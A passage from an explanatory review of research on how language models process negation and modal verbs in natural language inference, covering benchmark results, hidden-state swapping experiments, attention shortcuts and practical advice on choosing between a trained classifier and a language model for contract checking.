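The tasks and models in these studies differ too much to show what reasoning contributes. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares models more closely, using 200 short inferences and seven open-weight models, some trained to reason at length. The reasoning models matched everyday judgment almost perfectly when formal logic agreed with it, but did much worse when the two conflicted. For example, most people accept that someone who may take the train may also not take it, but standard logic doesn't support the inference. Non-reasoning models told to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgment, and asking the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly.

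This matters for NLI pairs such as "Lena may use the north gate" and "Lena may stay away from the north gate", where a reasoning model might well give the strict label, neutral, and some readers would disagree. But the study included no closed frontier models, and none of the frontier results above comes from ordinary three-label NLI pairs.

### Seven open models on matching and different events

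Doan and colleagues tested NLI directly, on smaller open models. Their formula, r = m × p₁ × p₂, gives the label for one premise and one hypothesis. With several premise sentences, the formula applies to each one and the results are added up:

r = m₁p₁p_c + m₂p₂p_c + m₃p₃p_c

Here p_c is the polarity of the hypothesis. At most one premise sentence describes the same event as the hypothesis, so the others have an m of 0 and contribute nothing. Doan and colleagues propose that language models compute the label in roughly this way.

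The prompts contained one or three short sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim. The model had to choose T (must be true), F (must be false) or U (cannot be determined). Doan and colleagues compared the scores for the three letters as the next token, so the models had no chance to reason step by step. There were three tests:

- **Matching events:** one premise sentence describes the same event as the claim, with "did not" in neither, either or both. This test had 4,000 prompts.
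- **Different events:** the premise differs from the claim in at least one of subject, verb and object, so the answer is always U. This test had 16,000 prompts.
- **Selection:** one of three premise sentences matches the claim, and the model has to disregard the other two. This test had 18,000 prompts.

| Model | Matching events | Different events | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
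| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Three models scored above 85% on every test, and the other four scored below 60% when the events differed. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered T to nearly every item, so they were ignoring the rest of the input as well as "not".

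The results for OLMo 3 and Granite are harder to interpret. Both models did well on matching events but often gave a definite answer when the events were unrelated. In the eight-pair design, the rule "contradiction if exactly one sentence contains 'not'" would produce an extreme version of this pattern, scoring 100% on matching events and 0% on different ones. But the scores for different events combine prompts with and without "did not", so these models may instead have treated any mismatch as a contradiction, as smaller classifiers did with the apple and the banana.

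The selection test gives better evidence that a model can distinguish a relevant "not" from an irrelevant one. In Qwen3-8B, adding or removing "not" in the matching sentence changed the gap between the scores for T and F 37 times as much as doing so in another sentence. In Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15. A rule that only checked for "not" anywhere in the premise would respond about equally to both changes.

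### Swapping parts of the hidden state

A correct answer doesn't show how a model arrived at it. Doan and colleagues therefore changed numbers inside Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini while the models were processing a prompt. At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. The method uses two prompts, a base and a source:

1. Run both prompts and record the hidden state at the same layer and position in each.
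2. Replace part of the base prompt's hidden state with the same part of the source's: h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base).
3. Let the model finish the base prompt, and check whether its answer is the one the formula predicts.

P selects the part to replace. If the two hidden states were (3, 4) and (1, 9) and the relevant part was the first number, h′ would be (1, 4). In the real models, the part is a combination of 64 directions. Training finds these directions by searching for swaps that produce the predicted answers, while the language model's parameters stay fixed.

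Such a search could find a part that only holds the source prompt's final answer. To rule this out, Doan and colleagues included cases where copying that answer would be wrong. Suppose the base prompt affirms John's visit in both sentences and the source prompt denies it in both, so the answer to each is T. If the swap transfers only the claim's polarity, the model should treat the base prompt as an affirmative premise with a negated claim and answer F.

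The table shows how often the models gave the predicted answer for the layer that worked best. Each figure is the lowest score on any check for that part.

| Information swapped | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, before answer | Qwen3-8B, before answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the premise | 68.3% | 70.2% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the claim | 77.0% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 13.3% |
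| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Whether the events match | 88.4% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

The separate polarities were much easier to swap at the end of the claim than just before the answer. We'd expect this if the models first register each polarity and then combine them.

Doan and colleagues also swapped two parts at once, transferring both a match and a polarity relation into prompts with different events, where the answer is U. The models gave the intended T or F between 63% and 98% of the time, compared with at most 12.5% when only one part was swapped. The two kinds of information therefore seem to work together, as in the formula.

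The scores above 99% are limited evidence, because when the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is T, so the swap may just be transferring the decision. Doan and colleagues also took the polarity relation from source prompts whose events did not match. When that relation was the same as in the base prompt, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so at most 13.5% of the time. The models evidently don't store polarity agreement in a form that works in every context.

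Swaps using directions found with "did not" also worked at least 98% of the time for "never", "failed to" and three other ways of expressing negation. Since "failed to" contains no negation word, this part of the hidden state must represent more than the presence of "not".

The results carried over only partly to MultiNLI. Doan and colleagues used 155 groups of four pairs, with negation in neither sentence, one of them or both. Always answering T would get half the pairs right. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the pairs right, and all four pairs right in 54.8% of the groups. Phi-4 Mini got only 54.8% of the pairs right, and all four in 18.1% of the groups. Swaps that should have reversed the answer produced exactly the right label 83% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 65% in Phi-4 Mini.

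Making the models treat unrelated events as matching was harder (64% and 66%) than making them treat matching events as unrelated (78% and 89%). Doan and colleagues think the bottleneck in natural text may be recognizing that two sentences describe the same event. That seems plausible, because matching sentences in the synthetic data share a subject, verb and object, while people usually describe an event in different words. Phi-4 Mini's results show that a model can have much of the right mechanism and still do badly on ordinary sentences.

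### A shortcut that ignores "not"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that models that often answered incorrectly still had a working response to negation. The task was sentence completion, not NLI. Each model continued prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and an answer counted as correct if a word like "dog" scored higher than "frog". The dataset has 648 pairs of prompts, each with a negative version and a positive one that replaces "not" with "indeed". The six models each had about 7 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions.

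Zhou and colleagues also measured whether "not" moved the scores in the right direction. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" 9 to 3 in the positive prompt and 7 to 6 in the negated one. The model still prefers "frog", so its answer is wrong, but "not" reduced the lead from 6 to 1. The table shows how often the scores moved in the right direction.

| Model | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Scores moved the right way | Negated prompts right, late attention disabled |
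|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The last column comes from an experiment on attention, the step in each layer that passes information from one token to another. From a chosen layer onward, Zhou and colleagues let each token draw only on itself and on the marker at the start of the text. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points. They conclude that late attention layers add a simple association, such as that between "amphibian" and "frog", which can outweigh the model's correct response to "not". The figures are for the best starting layer in each model, so they slightly overstate the gain. About a third of the answers were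 still wrong.

Yoon and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the model's response to "not" can be too weak. In Gemma 3 12B, they examined a component that attends to the words pointing to the original answer, such as "Spain" in a question about its capital. Negation reduced this attention from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original one. Doubling negation's effect on a selected set of neurons changed the answer in about 41% of the failures. The two explanations are compatible, since a shortcut can more easily outweigh a weak correction.

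Zhou and colleagues found a correct response to "not" underlying wrong answers, along with a shortcut that competes with it. Doan and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind right answers, in two models chosen because they had passed the tests. They did not examine the hidden states of the four models that failed, so we don't know whether those models also have a mechanism that a shortcut overrides. It would be unsafe to assume they don't, because the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 answered T to nearly everything in one study, while the untuned version's scores moved the right way 97% of the time in the other.

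The shortcut that Zhou and colleagues describe is also the opposite of treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Of the two studies' tests, the different-events test comes closest to checking for that overreaction. Three quarters of its prompts contained "did not", yet the three best models answered U at least 94.8% of the time, so they rarely overreacted to the phrase in simple sentences. Neither study covers modal verbs, frontier models or step-by-step reasoning.

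A model's results on one task also don't reliably predict its results on another. Gemma 3 12B scored at least 94.8% on all three NLI tests, but it repeated its original answer to 53% of the negated questions in Yoon and colleagues' study.

### Choosing between a classifier and a language model

A large language model's extra computation matters most when there are many pairs to label. A contract with 80 sentences and 17 hypotheses requires 1,360 comparisons, so 1,000 such contracts require 1.36 million. An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 23 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million, and needs roughly 23 times as much computation per token. The prompt's instructions and any step-by-step reasoning add more tokens. Having the language model read a whole contract and all 17 hypotheses at once reduces the difference, but makes it harder to trace an error to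 a particular sentence.

The classifier also costs money, mainly for labelled examples. If a company has many similar documents and can label a few thousand pairs, a trained classifier is probably the better choice. Tan and Blanco's near-perfect scores on ScoNe after fine-tuning suggest this. A language model makes more sense if the documents vary a lot or labelled pairs are scarce.

A developer can also combine the classifier with a language model. In the earlier contract example, the classifier flagged 174 of 1,000 pairs, of which 80 were real conflicts. If a language model checked only those 174 pairs instead of all 1,000, it would process 83% fewer pairs and might remove most of the 94 false alarms. It couldn't recover the 20 conflicts the classifier missed, so the developer might want to lower the classifier's threshold and send more pairs to the language model.

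Consistency is easier to guarantee with a classifier because language models often choose their words partly at random. Users can normally limit this randomness with a setting called temperature, but the frontier reasoning models that Bao and colleagues tested didn't offer it. The company that runs a model may also replace it. A developer should therefore record the exact model version and prompt, run each test pair several times, and repeat the tests after any change.

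Small changes of wording can also affect a large language model's answers. Hasan and colleagues tested the mistaken inference that two things are probably both true because each is probable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time when the premises were about two people attending the same event, but 56% when they were about one person doing two things.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a useful check for contradictory answers. It asks a model whether the premises entail a conclusion and then, in a separate prompt, whether they entail its negation. For NLI, the two answers translate into a label:

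| Hypothesis follows? | Its negation follows? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Entailment |
| No | Yes | Contradiction |
| No | No | Neutral |
| Yes | Yes | Inconsistent, unless the premise contradicts itself |

This doubles the number of prompts, and somebody has to write the negations correctly. The paper takes them from a dataset that supplies a verified negation for each conclusion. With modal verbs, for example, the negation of "Lena must use the north gate" is "Lena need not use the north gate". If the negation used "must not" instead, the check would label some contradictions as neutral.

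The developer should test whichever system they choose on the same controlled pairs for negation and modal verbs. For a language model, this means using the exact prompt planned for real documents, including its definitions of the labels and its instructions about when to assume that two sentences describe the same event. The sentences should be new, because the model may have trained on published test items. The developer should check "must" especially carefully, since GPT-4o treated almost any everyday sentence containing a modal verb as an obligation. If the language model fails, rewriting the definitions in the prompt is an easy first fix, but the developer then needs a fresh set of pairs to find out whether it worked.
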